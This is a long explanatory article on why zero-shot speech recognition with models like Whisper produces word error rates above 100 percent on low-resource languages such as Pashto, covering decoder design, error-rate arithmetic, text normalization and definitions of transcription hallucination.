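# Zero-shot speech recognition failures on low-resource languages: word error rates above 100 percent, insertions and hallucinated text

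## How speech models such as Whisper turn audio into text

Automatic speech recognition systems convert recorded speech into written text. Whisper, a family of models that OpenAI first released in 2022, is among the most widely used, and OpenAI lists about a hundred languages for it. Its accuracy varies enormously between languages. Rahman (2026), in *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto*, measured a word error rate (WER) of 461 percent for the medium-sized Whisper model on Pashto, which some 60 to 80 million people speak as a first language. WER is the number of words substituted, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, called the reference. Whisper-medium therefore made about 4.6 errors for every word in the reference, while an empty transcript would have scored 100 percent. Another model, SeamlessM4T, scored 39.7 percent on the same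 recordings, so the recordings were usable.

A score as high as 461 percent has a lot to do with the way Whisper produces text.

### One clip on its way through Whisper

Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. If a volunteer reads out a Pashto sentence that lasts six seconds, the software fills the remaining 24 seconds with silence. It cuts recordings longer than 30 seconds into windows and transcribes them in turn. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, describes how the model then turns the audio into text.

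The software first converts the sound wave, sampled 16,000 times per second, into a spectrogram, a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Each cell holds the strength of the sound at that time and frequency. Each column summarises 25 milliseconds of audio, and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds, so a 30-second window yields 3,000 columns. A column has 80 values, one for each frequency band on the Mel scale, which divides low pitches more finely than high ones, as human hearing does.

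The spectrogram goes into the encoder, the half of the network that processes sound. Its first two layers, which are small, merge neighbouring columns and halve their number, leaving 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. A stack of Transformer layers (24 in Whisper-medium) then recomputes the numbers at each position using those at all the other positions. The encoder outputs 1,500 lists of numbers, which have yet to be turned into text. About 300 of them cover the six seconds of Pashto.

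The decoder, the other half of the network, produces the text as a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text ranging from a fragment of a letter to a whole word. Whisper's tokens are built from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so a sequence of them can spell any character in any script. The vocabulary therefore doesn't prevent Whisper from transcribing a Pashto clip with letters that Pashto doesn't use.

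Before any words, the decoder's sequence contains a few control tokens:

1. A start token marks the beginning of the transcript.
2. A language token names the language of the speech. The original models have 99 of these. The model predicts the token itself unless the user sets it, as Rahman did for every Pashto clip. For a window without speech, the training target at this point is a special no-speech token.
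3. A task token selects either transcription in the same language or translation into English.
4. A further token switches timestamps off. Without it, the decoder mixes time markers into the text, in steps of 20 milliseconds.

The decoder then generates the transcript one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, using the encoder's output and all the tokens so far. In greedy decoding, the simplest procedure, the software appends the most probable token to the sequence and runs the decoder again. Beam search, a common alternative, keeps several candidate sequences and picks the best at the end. Either way, decoding continues until the decoder produces an end token or reaches a limit that the software sets. The sample code in the model card for OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3*, a later version, sets that limit at 448 new tokens, whether the audio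 contains one second of speech or thirty.

In long recordings, the decoder may also receive the text of the previous window, placed before the start token. OpenAI included such text in half of the training examples, hoping that earlier sentences would help resolve unclear audio. The earlier text matters less for the short clips in most multilingual tests.

### The decoder as a language model

A decoder that conditions each token on the tokens before it is autoregressive. If x stands for the audio and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the transcript, the probability of the whole transcript is a product with one factor per token:

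P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Without the x, this formula would describe an ordinary language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. For this reason Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder "an audio-conditional language model". It uses both the sound and the patterns of written text it learned in training. With clear English audio, the two mostly agree. After "thank you very", both point to "much", and if a cough covers the last word, the text patterns alone will usually supply the right one.

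When the audio carries little information that the model can use, the model must still give some token the highest probability at each step, and the preceding text and the training data determine which one. The result can be a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. Radford and colleagues report a mild form of this in early versions of Whisper. Many transcripts on the internet name the speaker, so the models learned to write speakers' names too, although a 30-second window rarely reveals them. The names were plausible but almost always wrong. Brief extra training on transcripts without names removed this behaviour.

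Audio without any speech is the extreme case. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran the large-v3 model on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background noise of an empty room. The output contained words for 61.9 percent of the clips and at least a punctuation mark for all of them. The sample is small, and Zolkepli used greedy decoding without the retries that OpenAI's own procedure applies to doubtful output, so the percentage is a poor guide to ordinary use. The test still shows that the decoder readily writes text when there is no speech. Zolkepli attributes this to the language model taking over where the acoustic evidence is weak. Whisper has a no-speech token, so Zolkepli's claim that it cannot emit a token for silence is too strong, but Radford and colleagues found that this token's probability was not enough to identify silent segments.

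Unlike silence, Pashto speech contains the information needed for a transcript, but the result depends on how much of it a model with little Pashto training can turn into something useful to the decoder. In the large-v3 model card, OpenAI offers a similar hypothesis, that the models invent text because they combine predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. The company expects invented and repeated text to be worse in languages with less training data. The card contains no experiment that tests this explanation.

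### CTC, a decoder without a language model

Other speech models use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which constrains the text they produce much more. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. The encoder again divides the audio into steps of 20 milliseconds, but a single simple layer replaces the decoder. For each step, this layer chooses one label, either a character or a "blank" that stands for no character. The software then merges runs of the same label and deletes the blanks.

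Say somebody pronounces the English word "book" in 200 milliseconds. That makes ten slices of audio, and the labels might be as follows, with a dash for the blank:

b b – o o – o k k –

Merging the repeats gives b – o – o k –, and deleting the blanks gives "book". The blank between the two o's keeps them from merging. Ten slices can yield at most ten characters, because each slice contributes at most one label and the later steps only remove labels. For the six-second Pashto sentence, the limit is 300 characters.

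That ceiling is fairly loose, as few people speak at close to 50 characters a second, and a CTC model can in principle score above 100 percent too. The other difference, which may matter more, is that a CTC model of this kind does not use its own text as input. Whisper does, so a wrong or repeated word changes the probabilities of everything that follows.

Autoregressive models can be more accurate than CTC models, which helps explain why many developers choose them. Keren and colleagues paired both kinds of decoder with the same type of encoder and tested them on a standard set of 102 languages. The largest autoregressive model had an average character error rate (CER, which is like WER but counted in characters) of 6.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the largest CTC model. Some of that gap may come from the language codes that the autoregressive model received as an extra input.

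### Whisper's training data and later versions

OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Only 117,000 of those hours are transcribed speech in languages other than English, divided very unequally among 96 languages. Another 125,000 hours pair non-English speech with English translations, which leaves roughly 438,000 hours of English speech with English transcripts.

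The supervision was "weak" because nobody checked the transcripts one by one. Radford and colleagues relied on automatic filters to remove transcripts that looked like the output of other speech recognition systems, for instance because they were all in capitals or never contained a comma. Another filter removed pairs from the transcription data if the audio and text were in different languages. If the text was English, the mismatched pair became a translation example. The researchers also inspected sources with high error rates by hand and removed the worst. They kept some audio without speech to give the models examples of windows with nothing to transcribe.

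Whisper comes in several sizes, and OpenAI has revised the largest one more than once.

| Model | Parameters | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Training audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 39 million | 4 | 4 | 680,000 hours |
| base | 74 million | 6 | 6 | 680,000 hours |
| small | 244 million | 12 | 12 | 680,000 hours |
| medium | 769 million | 24 | 24 | 680,000 hours |
| large, large-v2 | 1,550 million | 32 | 32 | 680,000 hours |
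| large-v3 | 1,550 million | 32 | 32 | 5 million hours |
| large-v3-turbo | 809 million | 32 | 4 | fine-tuned from a cut-down large-v3 |

Large-v2 was trained on the same data for two and a half times as many passes, with some added techniques against overfitting. Large-v3 uses a finer spectrogram (128 frequency bands instead of 80), has a language token for Cantonese and was trained on far more audio. Large-v2 generated the transcripts for 4 million of the 5 million hours, so its mistakes could end up in large-v3's training text. OpenAI reports that large-v3 makes 10 to 20 percent fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages. The turbo version is large-v3 with 28 of its 32 decoder layers removed and some further training. The model card for OpenAI's *whisper large v3 turbo* describes it as much faster with a minor loss of quality, but doesn't break that loss down by language.

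These models are still heavily used. According to Zolkepli, large-v3 had roughly 4.6 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026.

### What "zero-shot" means

Researchers describe scores such as the 461 percent on Pashto as "zero-shot," a term they use in two easily confused ways.

Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" for a test on an unfamiliar dataset. Many speech datasets come with a training part and a test part, and they ran Whisper on the test part without first training it on the training part. The language can still be familiar to the model, so Whisper's English scores are also zero-shot in this sense. Rahman uses the term in the same way. Pashto is nominally supported, since Whisper has a language token for it.

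Keren and colleagues define zero-shot recognition as recognizing a language that was missing from the training data, and they tested it on 32 languages held back from training, including German. For the German sentence "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"), a CTC model with no German training wrote "vas comt als nekstes", and an autoregressive model's output differed from that by one letter. Three of the four words are wrong, but a German reader could work out the meaning. The output is also about as long as it should be, so an unfamiliar language does not by itself make an autoregressive decoder produce too much text.

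Over all 32 languages, the CTC model had an average character error rate (CER) of 26.3 percent and the plain autoregressive model 31.0 percent, so the autoregressive design lost its advantage on new languages. A version that received ten recordings with their transcripts just before each test clip had a CER of 14.4 percent. The term "zero-shot" fits this version only loosely because it receives ten examples, although it was not trained on the language.

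Both meanings can apply to the same score. Whisper is regularly evaluated on FLEURS, a test set covering 102 languages, and its original training data contained nothing for 20 of them.

### The test sets and the other models

FLEURS (Few-shot Learning Evaluation of Universal Representations of Speech) contains recordings of people reading the same sentences in 102 languages, which makes it convenient for comparisons. Its Pashto test set has 512 recordings, made in controlled conditions. Common Voice, maintained by the Mozilla Foundation, is larger and less controlled. Volunteers use their own devices to record themselves reading sentences, in about 130 languages so far. Its numbered releases differ in content, so a score on Common Voice 9 is not directly comparable with one on Common Voice 24. Rahman used release 24, which has 13,643 usable Pashto test recordings.

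The choice of test set can greatly change the error rate. The 461 percent comes from Common Voice, while the same model scored 204.6 percent on FLEURS. Radford and colleagues had reported a lower figure, 119.4 percent, for Whisper-medium on Pashto in FLEURS. The two studies cleaned up the text differently before scoring it and may also have decoded the audio differently. Very high error rates are therefore best read as a sign that transcription has failed badly, and the exact values are less reliable. Both test sets also consist of people reading aloud, and conversation is usually harder to transcribe.

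Three other multilingual systems, all from Meta, serve as points of comparison for Whisper:

- MMS (Massively Multilingual Speech) is a CTC model for about 1,100 languages, with training data that consists largely of Bible readings.
- SeamlessM4T handles both transcription and translation, and its second version has 2.3 billion parameters and converts speech to text in about 100 languages.
- Omnilingual ASR, the system of Keren and colleagues, covers more than 1,600 languages and comes in CTC and autoregressive versions.

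These systems' scores are not always directly comparable with Whisper's. Omnilingual ASR's training data included the public dataset FLEURS, so its FLEURS scores are probably not zero-shot in the sense that Whisper's are.

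## What a word error rate above 100 percent means

To compute a WER, scoring software lines up the output with the reference and sorts the words into four groups. A correct word is the same in both texts. A substitution pairs a reference word with a different output word. A deletion is a reference word without a partner in the output, and an insertion is an output word without a partner in the reference. If S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the reference, then

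WER = (S + D + I) / N

The result can exceed 1, or 100 percent, because the number of insertions has no limit except the length of the output.

### An alignment by hand

Morris (2003), in *An Information Theoretic Measure of Sequence Recognition Performance*, takes "the cat sat on the mat" as the reference and "cat to sat ton mat" as the output. They line up like this:

| Reference | Output | Label |
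|---|---|---|
| the | – | deletion |
| cat | cat | correct |
| – | to | insertion |
| sat | sat | correct |
| on | ton | substitution |
| the | – | deletion |
| mat | mat | correct |

One substitution, two deletions and one insertion make four errors. The reference has six words, so the WER is 4/6, or 66.7 percent.

The software looks for the alignment with the fewest errors, and here several tie. It could also pair "the" with "cat", "cat" with "to" and "on" with "ton", and delete only the second "the". That makes three substitutions and one deletion, again four errors. The WER stays the same, but there is no longer an insertion and only two words count as correct.

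Ties like this become more common as recognition gets worse, because there are fewer correct words to align the two texts by. *From WER and RIL to MER and WIL* (Morris, Maier and Green, 2004) defends the usual procedure of weighting all three kinds of error equally as optimal. *Evaluating the performance of connected-word speech recognition systems* (Hunt, 1988) had reported simulations in which this procedure was generally reliable when recognition was good but had serious shortcomings when it was poor. Published breakdowns of very high error rates into substitutions, deletions and insertions are therefore approximate.

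### Why the output must be too long

Every reference word is correct, substituted or deleted. If C is the number of correct words, then N = S + D + C. A WER above 100 percent means that there are more errors than reference words:

S + D + I > S + D + C

Subtracting S + D from both sides leaves I > C, so the WER exceeds 100 percent exactly when insertions outnumber correct words. Ties between alignments don't affect this rule, because I − C always equals the number of errors minus N.

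A model's word error rate exceeds 100 percent when it inserts more words than it gets right. On a 100-word reference transcript, a model that gets 80 words right exceeds 100 percent only if it inserts more than 80 words, but a single insertion is enough if it gets none right.

For a single clip, the number of words in the output, M, sets both a lower and an upper bound on the word error rate. Here M = S + C + I, where S, C and I are the numbers of substituted, correct and inserted words.

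- **Lower limit.** Subtracting N from M gives M − N = I − D. The number of errors is at least I, so it is also at least M − N.
- **Upper limit.** Pair the words in order, the first with the first and so on. In the worst case every pair is wrong, and each leftover word in the longer text adds one more error. The total is then the larger of M and N. The software picks the best alignment, which can't have more errors than this one.

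Together:

M − N ≤ errors ≤ max(M, N)

If a clip's WER is above 100 percent, its output must have more words than the reference, because an output of equal or shorter length cannot have more errors than the reference has words. If the output is more than twice as long as the reference, the WER exceeds 100 percent even if the output contains the whole reference without a mistake, because the extra words alone outnumber the words in the reference.

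Suppose a model transcribes "the cat sat on the mat" as "the cat" followed by "sat" ten times. Of the 12 words in the output, three are correct, three replace "on the mat", and six are insertions. That makes nine errors against six reference words, a WER of 150 percent.

### From one clip to a whole test set

For a test set, researchers usually add up the errors in all the clips and divide by the total number of reference words. The rule that insertions must outnumber correct words still holds for these totals, because both counts add up across clips, but the rule about length no longer holds.

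Suppose a test set has two clips of ten words each. The model writes nothing for the first, which gives ten deletions, and 11 wrong words for the second, which gives ten substitutions and one insertion. That makes 21 errors for 20 reference words, or 105 percent, even though the model wrote only 11 words. A WER of 105 percent for a test set therefore proves only that the output for at least one clip was longer than its reference. Rahman found such a mixture in Whisper-medium's outputs on the Pashto part of FLEURS, where about 1.6 percent were empty or nearly so and others were far too long.

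A score far above 100 percent shows that some transcripts were too long. For each error beyond the number of reference words in a clip, the transcript must be at least one word longer than the reference. Whisper-medium scored 461 percent on Pashto in Common Voice, so its overlong transcripts contained at least 3.6 surplus words for every reference word in the entire test set. At least 78 percent of all the errors must have been insertions.

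The same arithmetic can be used to check published figures. *Dissecting ASR Failures in Low-Resource South Asian Languages* (Azeemi, Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a WER of 165.3 percent for Whisper-medium on Pashto in another release of Common Voice, so at least 39.5 percent of those errors must be insertions. The paper also reports an insertion share of 27 percent for the model on Pashto, which can be right only if it is some kind of average, perhaps one that includes the paper's FLEURS test, where the WER was 103.5 percent.

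A few clips can also distort a score that looks moderate. Suppose a model transcribes 100 clips of ten words each. It makes two errors in each of the first 99, then gets stuck on the last and writes 300 wrong words. That is 198 + 300 = 498 errors for 1,000 reference words, a WER of 49.8 percent. Without the last clip, it would be 20 percent. A model that gets half the words wrong in every clip would score about the same, although a user would have a very different experience. The median WER per clip, which is 20 percent for the first model, or the share of clips above 100 percent would distinguish the two models.

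### Character error rate and two measures with a ceiling

CER applies the same formula to characters, usually including spaces, and has no upper limit either.

Morris objected that WER has no upper limit and that it treats insertions and deletions unequally at high error rates. If the reference has 20 words and the output consists of ten of them, the WER is 50 percent. If the reference is the ten-word text and the output is the 20-word text, the WER is 100 percent. Morris and colleagues proposed two alternatives that give the same result in both cases.

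The match error rate (MER) divides the errors by the number of rows in the alignment, including the insertions:

MER = (S + D + I) / (S + D + I + C)

Word information lost (WIL) combines the share of reference words that the model got right with the share of output words that are right:

WIL = 1 − (C / N) × (C / M)

Morris derived WIL from information theory to approximate the proportion of the information in the reference that the output fails to preserve. MER and WIL are both 50 percent for the 20-word and ten-word texts, whichever is the reference, and neither can exceed 100 percent. Unlike WER, they depend on how the software resolves ties between alignments. In the cat example, the first alignment gives an MER of 57.1 percent and a WIL of 70 percent, and the second gives an MER of 66.7 percent and a WIL of 86.7 percent.

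A ceiling has a cost when a model fails completely, as a study of Assamese, a language of northeastern India with about 15 million speakers, illustrates. Das, Laskar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models*, tested Whisper-small on 394 clips from Common Voice before giving it any training on Assamese:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
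| WER | 201.27 percent |
| CER | 190.91 percent |
| MER | 100 percent |
| WIL | 100 percent |
| Output words aligned with no reference word | 101.27 per 100 reference words |

Because the model got no words right, C is zero, and MER and WIL are both 100 percent. An empty transcript would get the same two scores, and so would a loop of 400 wrong words. WER, however, increases with each inserted word. Substitutions and deletions account for exactly 100 percentage points of it, since every reference word was either substituted or deleted, and insertions account for the remaining 101.27.

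Das and colleagues also report that 55.52 percent of the output words were insertions. If both insertion rates were calculated over all the clips combined, the model wrote about 182 words for every 100 reference words. About 81 of the output words replaced reference words and 101 were insertions, while 19 reference words had no counterpart in the output. Some outputs were therefore much too long and others too short, including a single letter for a ten-word sentence.

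The sample outputs include repeated commas, a long run of the letter d and a repeated Hindi syllable. A run of letters without spaces counts as one word, so it barely raises WER, whereas CER rises with every letter.

Other samples follow the audio quite closely. One reference begins with words that sound roughly like "mondolor ghoror pora khobor ahil", and Whisper wrote "món dolor kóror bóra kóbor ahi" in Latin letters. An Assamese speaker could probably recognize much of this. A WIL of 100 percent means only that no whole word matched in spelling. These samples contradict Das and colleagues' conclusion, based on the MER and WIL, that the model captured no information from the reference.

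### High scores without invented text

Several cases show that a word error rate (WER) above 100 percent is not a safe basis for inferring either severe hallucination or output in the wrong language. Das and colleagues write that such a rate "clearly indicates" severe hallucination, and they cite their hallucination rate as support. But they define that rate as the share of output words that align with no reference word, so it measures insertions. WER cannot exceed 100 percent without insertions, so the hallucination rate adds no independent evidence. Azeemi and colleagues instead call a WER above 100 percent a "reliable signal" that a model is writing in the wrong language.

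**Splitting words.** Agglutinative languages build long words out of many parts, and writers can sometimes choose between one long word and two shorter ones. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) collects pairs of acceptable spellings of the same spoken sentence. In a five-word Māori sentence, writing "roro hiko" instead of "rorohiko" ("computer") counts as a substitution and an insertion, so the WER is 40 percent. The CER is only 4.2 percent because the spellings differ by a single space. In a four-word Malayalam sentence, a split and a small spelling difference in another word produce a WER of 75 percent and a CER of 9.1 percent.

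If the output has no other errors, splitting words in two pushes the WER above 100 percent only when more than half of the words are split, since each split adds one insertion and removes one correct word. None of the split sentences that Thennal D K and colleagues list has that many splits. Splitting could easily raise a score of 90 percent above 100, but it probably doesn't explain a score of 200 percent. Joining words can't push the WER above 100 percent, because it makes the output shorter.

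Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so software that splits text at spaces treats a whole sentence as one word. In a Japanese pair from the same collection, one text writes the word for "wife" with a Chinese character and the other writes it phonetically. The WER is 100 percent and the CER is 9.5 percent. If a model also inserted two spaces into its otherwise perfect output, the output would count as three words against one in the reference, and the WER would be 300 percent. Radford and colleagues avoided this for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao and Burmese by putting a space between all the characters before scoring, which in effect turns WER into CER.

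A faulty reference transcript can push the WER above 100 percent even when the model's output is correct. If somebody speaks 20 words and the reference stops after eight, a perfect output has 12 insertions and a WER of 150 percent. Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) report in *WaxalNet* that some references inflated the WER in a collection of spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. They removed clips shorter than 1.5 seconds and clips whose transcript would require more than four words per second. The words-per-second limit catches transcripts that are too long for their audio, but it can miss references that stop too early.

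Testing several models on the same references is a better safeguard. After the cleaning, Whisper-large-v3 still scored 117.3 percent on Amharic, 110.8 on Shona and 100.8 on Malagasy. Meta's MMS scored 50.5, 33.3 and 41.0 percent on those languages, so faulty references can't be the main problem.

A model's WER can exceed 100 percent even when its output roughly follows the audio. On the Pashto part of FLEURS, Rahman measured a WER of 100.6 percent for Whisper-small but a CER of only 49.3 percent. The WER exceeds 100 percent because there were six more insertions than correct words for every 1,000 reference words. The CER implies that at least 50.7 percent of the reference characters were correct, and text unrelated to the audio would be unlikely to match that many by chance. Most of the outputs lacked the letters that distinguish Pashto from Arabic and other neighbouring languages, which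 is enough to make many words wrong even where the model recognised the sounds fairly well.

Whisper-tiny had a WER of 297.0 percent and a CER of 337.7 percent on the same clips. The surplus here is actual text, not just extra spaces, so a CER far above 100 percent is stronger evidence of unsupported text than a high WER. A CER slightly above 100 percent is weaker evidence, because the same sounds may take more letters in another alphabet.

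Azeemi and colleagues base their "reliable signal" on evidence from Pashto. When they removed the clips with wrong-script or garbled output, Whisper-medium's WER fell from 165.3 percent to about 97 percent, so those clips clearly contained most of the extra words. But wrong-script output with the right number of words produces a WER of at most 100 percent, so something else must have added words. A WER below 100 percent doesn't rule out the wrong script. Whisper-large-v3 scored 89.8 percent on Pashto in Rahman's FLEURS test, although less than 1 percent of its outputs were in recognizably Pashto script.

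Hallucination can also leave the WER below 100 percent. If a model invents a fluent ten-word sentence for a ten-word clip, the WER is at most 100 percent, and one correct word lowers it to 90 percent.

### How text normalization changes the score

Before scoring, researchers normalize both texts so that differences in punctuation or capital letters don't count as errors. Radford and colleagues wrote detailed rules for English. For other languages they used a short general procedure, explaining that they lacked the linguistic knowledge to write rules for each:

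1. Delete anything in brackets or parentheses.
2. Convert the text to a standard form of Unicode, the system that assigns a code to every character. Where possible, this merges a letter and its accent into a single character.
3. Replace every mark, symbol and punctuation character with a space.
4. Convert the text to lower case and reduce consecutive spaces to one.

This works well in Finnish. Step 2 turns the letter ä into a single character, which Unicode classifies as a letter, so step 3 keeps it. But in Hindi and many other South Asian languages, a vowel after a consonant is written as a sign attached to that consonant. Unicode classifies these signs as marks, so step 3 replaces them with spaces.

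*What is lost in Normalization* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) shows the result with sentences that mean "This is an example". The four Hindi words "यह एक उदाहरण है" become five fragments, "यह एक उद हरण ह". The word for "example", *udaharan*, loses a vowel and splits in two. The two-word Malayalam sentence breaks into five pieces.

Normalization damages both the reference and the output, and this tends to lower the WER. Suppose a model writes the Hindi sentence with a long *i* instead of the long *a* after the *d* in *udaharan*. Without normalization, one of four words is wrong and the WER is 25 percent. Normalization removes the wrong vowel from the output and the right one from the reference, so both texts become the same five fragments and the WER is zero. An error that survives may affect only one fragment of a word instead of the whole word, and each error counts for less because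 the reference is split into more fragments.

Manohar and colleagues scored Whisper-small on FLEURS with and without this procedure, then did the same for versions that others had fine-tuned for each language.

| Language | WER without normalization | WER with normalization | Fall for the fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.9 percent | 65.0 percent | 10.7 points |
| Tamil | 93.3 percent | 51.8 percent | 21.3 points |
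| Malayalam | 287.4 percent | 135.2 percent | 34.1 points |

Some of this reduction is legitimate, since the procedure also removes punctuation. In English and Finnish, where it leaves the words intact, the original model's WER fell by 5.1 and 3.2 points. The much larger falls in the Indian languages must come mostly from the broken words. Malayalam stays above 100 percent with or without the procedure, and Manohar and colleagues attribute its score to many insertions.

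Other languages can change sides. The author of the blog post *Whisper's evaluated metrics are kind of wrong for a bunch of languages* rescored Whisper-medium on FLEURS with a procedure that keeps the vowel signs, and compared the results with OpenAI's published figures. Hindi rose from 26.8 to 58.1 percent. Five languages went from below 100 percent to above it:

| Language | OpenAI's figure | With vowel signs kept |
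|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 54.4 percent | 114.4 percent |
| Marathi | 63.2 percent | 109.8 percent |
| Kannada | 77.7 percent | 109.8 percent |
| Telugu | 82.8 percent | 122.4 percent |
| Khmer | 98.9 percent | 287.8 percent |

Khmer is written without spaces between words, but Radford and colleagues didn't include it among the languages in which they put spaces between letters. Removing Khmer's vowel signs had accidentally broken the text into pieces. When the signs are kept, each "word" is a long stretch of text, and the WER is a poor measure of how many real words were wrong.

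The new figures come from a fresh run of the model, so normalization may not explain the whole difference. The rate for Sindhi moved in the opposite direction, from 147.0 to 129.6 percent. Published scores for Whisper-medium on the Pashto part of FLEURS also vary widely, from 103.5 to 204.6 percent.

OpenAI's procedure is also used to evaluate other models. Manohar and colleagues found it in evaluations of Meta's MMS and SeamlessM4T. According to *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026), the Open ASR Leaderboard (a public ranking of speech recognition models) and NVIDIA's multilingual evaluations also use Whisper's normalization. A comment in the leaderboard code hosted by Hugging Face describes the normalization function as "keeping diacritics", which is true of Finnish but not of Hindi.

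Too little normalization raises the WER. Pashto texts contain two versions of the letter *yeh* that look the same but have different Unicode codes. Azeemi and colleagues counted 11,547 character errors caused by this difference alone. Merging such look-alikes lowered the Pashto WER by 3.1 points on average. A difference of that size matters when comparing good models, but it can't explain a WER of 165 percent.

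### The case for reporting character error rate

CER is much less sensitive to most of these problems. A split word adds one character error, languages without spaces need no special treatment, and a wrong vowel sign doesn't make a whole long word count as an error. Rouditchenko, Khurana and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Multilingual Self-Supervised and Weakly-Supervised Speech Pre-Training*, noticed that Whisper's normalizer lowered the WER considerably but the CER only slightly in languages where it adds spaces.

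Thennal D K and colleagues tested whether CER also agrees better with human judgement. For each of three languages, they had four models transcribe 50 clips, and twenty people proficient in the language rated the transcripts. The researchers ranked the four transcripts of each clip by rating and by error rate, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, with 100 percent meaning perfect agreement.

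| Language | Correlation with WER | Correlation with CER |
|---|---|---|
| English | 70.0 percent | 74.9 percent |
| Malayalam | 47.3 percent | 51.2 percent |
| Arabic | 40.9 percent | 46.4 percent |

CER did slightly better in all three languages. The researchers used fine-tuned versions of two of the models for Malayalam and Arabic because the originals performed poorly, so the ratings provide little information about the kind of output that produces a WER of 200 percent. For such output, CER is mainly useful for separating near misses, like those of Whisper-small on Pashto, from text unrelated to the reference.

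CER is harder to compare between languages because a character stands for a single sound in some scripts and a whole syllable in others. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (2026) points out that CER treats all substitutions alike, whether the two sounds are nearly identical or completely different, and that it can't isolate errors in tone. A good phonetic rendering in the wrong script also gets almost no credit. For 15 Indian languages, Josh Talks (2026) uses a version of WER that accepts several valid spellings of a word, but someone has to compile those spellings for each language.

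CER is therefore most useful when reported with WER, the number of insertions, and the length of the output relative to the reference. Even then, *Agentic Data Sampling Framework for Multilingual ASR via Linguistic-Aware Error-Driven Optimization* (2026) notes that neither error rate identifies the linguistic source of a mistake. To find out whether a model mistranscribed a sentence or hallucinated one, researchers have to compare the output with the audio.

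## Hallucinated text: definitions, detection and rates

Not every mismatch between a transcript and its audio is a hallucination, and researchers disagree about which mismatches count. Their hallucination rates therefore often measure different things.

### Three definitions and four test cases

The narrowest commonly used definition of hallucination in automatic speech recognition (ASR) covers only fluent text unrelated to the speech. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition and treats such text as one possible result of a wider failure, in which the audio no longer adequately guides the transcript.

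A broader definition covers any content that the audio doesn't support, fluent or not. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to mark every word or phrase with "no phonetic correspondence" to the recording.

Other researchers avoid the comparison by testing models on recordings without speech. The correct transcript is then empty, so *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) counts any text the model produces as hallucinated. Much of the team behind HALAS also used such recordings in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025). They explain that it is difficult to judge whether a wrong word is still connected to what the speaker said.

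The definitions give different answers for four common types of output:

| Output | Fluent text unrelated to the speech | Text with no phonetic correspondence | Any text for audio without speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mishearing, such as "this guy" for "the sky" | no | no | does not arise |
| A correct English translation of a Malagasy sentence | no, because the meaning is the same | yes | does not arise |
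| Gibberish | no, because it isn't fluent | yes, unless it follows the sounds | yes |
| "Thank you for watching", which nobody said | yes | yes | yes |

The translation is the most awkward case. Whisper can produce one because OpenAI also trained it to translate speech into English. Annotators who took the HALAS wording literally would have to mark nearly every word of a perfect translation. The HALAS annotators never faced this problem because all their recordings were in English.

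Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) define hallucination by meaning in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort transcripts into hallucinations, other errors and no error. They told it to label an output a hallucination if it significantly changed the meaning of the reference, so some mishearings count as hallucinations. Outputs with the same meaning as the reference were to be labeled as having no error, so a faithful translation might pass as correct.

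Researchers also disagree about whether gibberish and repetition count as hallucinations. *MOSEL* (2024), a collection of speech data for European Union languages, counts both long strings of random letters and a transcript that only repeats "Amen". Atwany and colleagues instruct their language model to classify repetitive nonsense under other errors. In HALAS, annotators had two labels for loops, and the choice depended on whether someone had spoken the repeated word.

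All three definitions in the table count the stock phrase as a hallucination if nobody said it. Testing on audio without speech removes any doubt about whether somebody did, but some of the text counted as hallucinated then describes the sound fairly well. For example, in a 2025 study, Barański and colleagues found that Whisper often wrote words such as "woof" for animal sounds.

### Hallucinations in transcripts with a low error rate

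Atwany and colleagues illustrate their definition with a made-up example. The reference is "The patient was advised to take paracetamol for fever and rest for two days." In the output, the patient takes amoxicillin and is to "undergo surgery immediately". Four substitutions and one deletion in 14 reference words give a WER of 35.7 percent, even though the reference does not mention surgery.

In HALAS, annotators found hallucinations in real transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25 percent, equivalent to one wrong word in a 16-word sentence.

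Atwany and colleagues also report that Whisper-large-v3 transcribed "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you," a completely invented transcript with a WER of exactly 100 percent.

A model can also transcribe everything correctly and then add words that nobody spoke. In an example from Koenecke (2024), a speaker said a 14-word sentence about a boy who was going to take an umbrella. Whisper got the sentence right, then added a passage in which the boy "killed a number of people". The added text is several times as long as the reference, which puts the WER far above 100 percent.

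### The harms that Koenecke and colleagues found

The umbrella example comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the study that made Whisper's hallucinations widely known. *Careless Whisper* examined recordings from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews whose speakers include people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. Zolkepli puts the number of clips at more than 13,000. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio.

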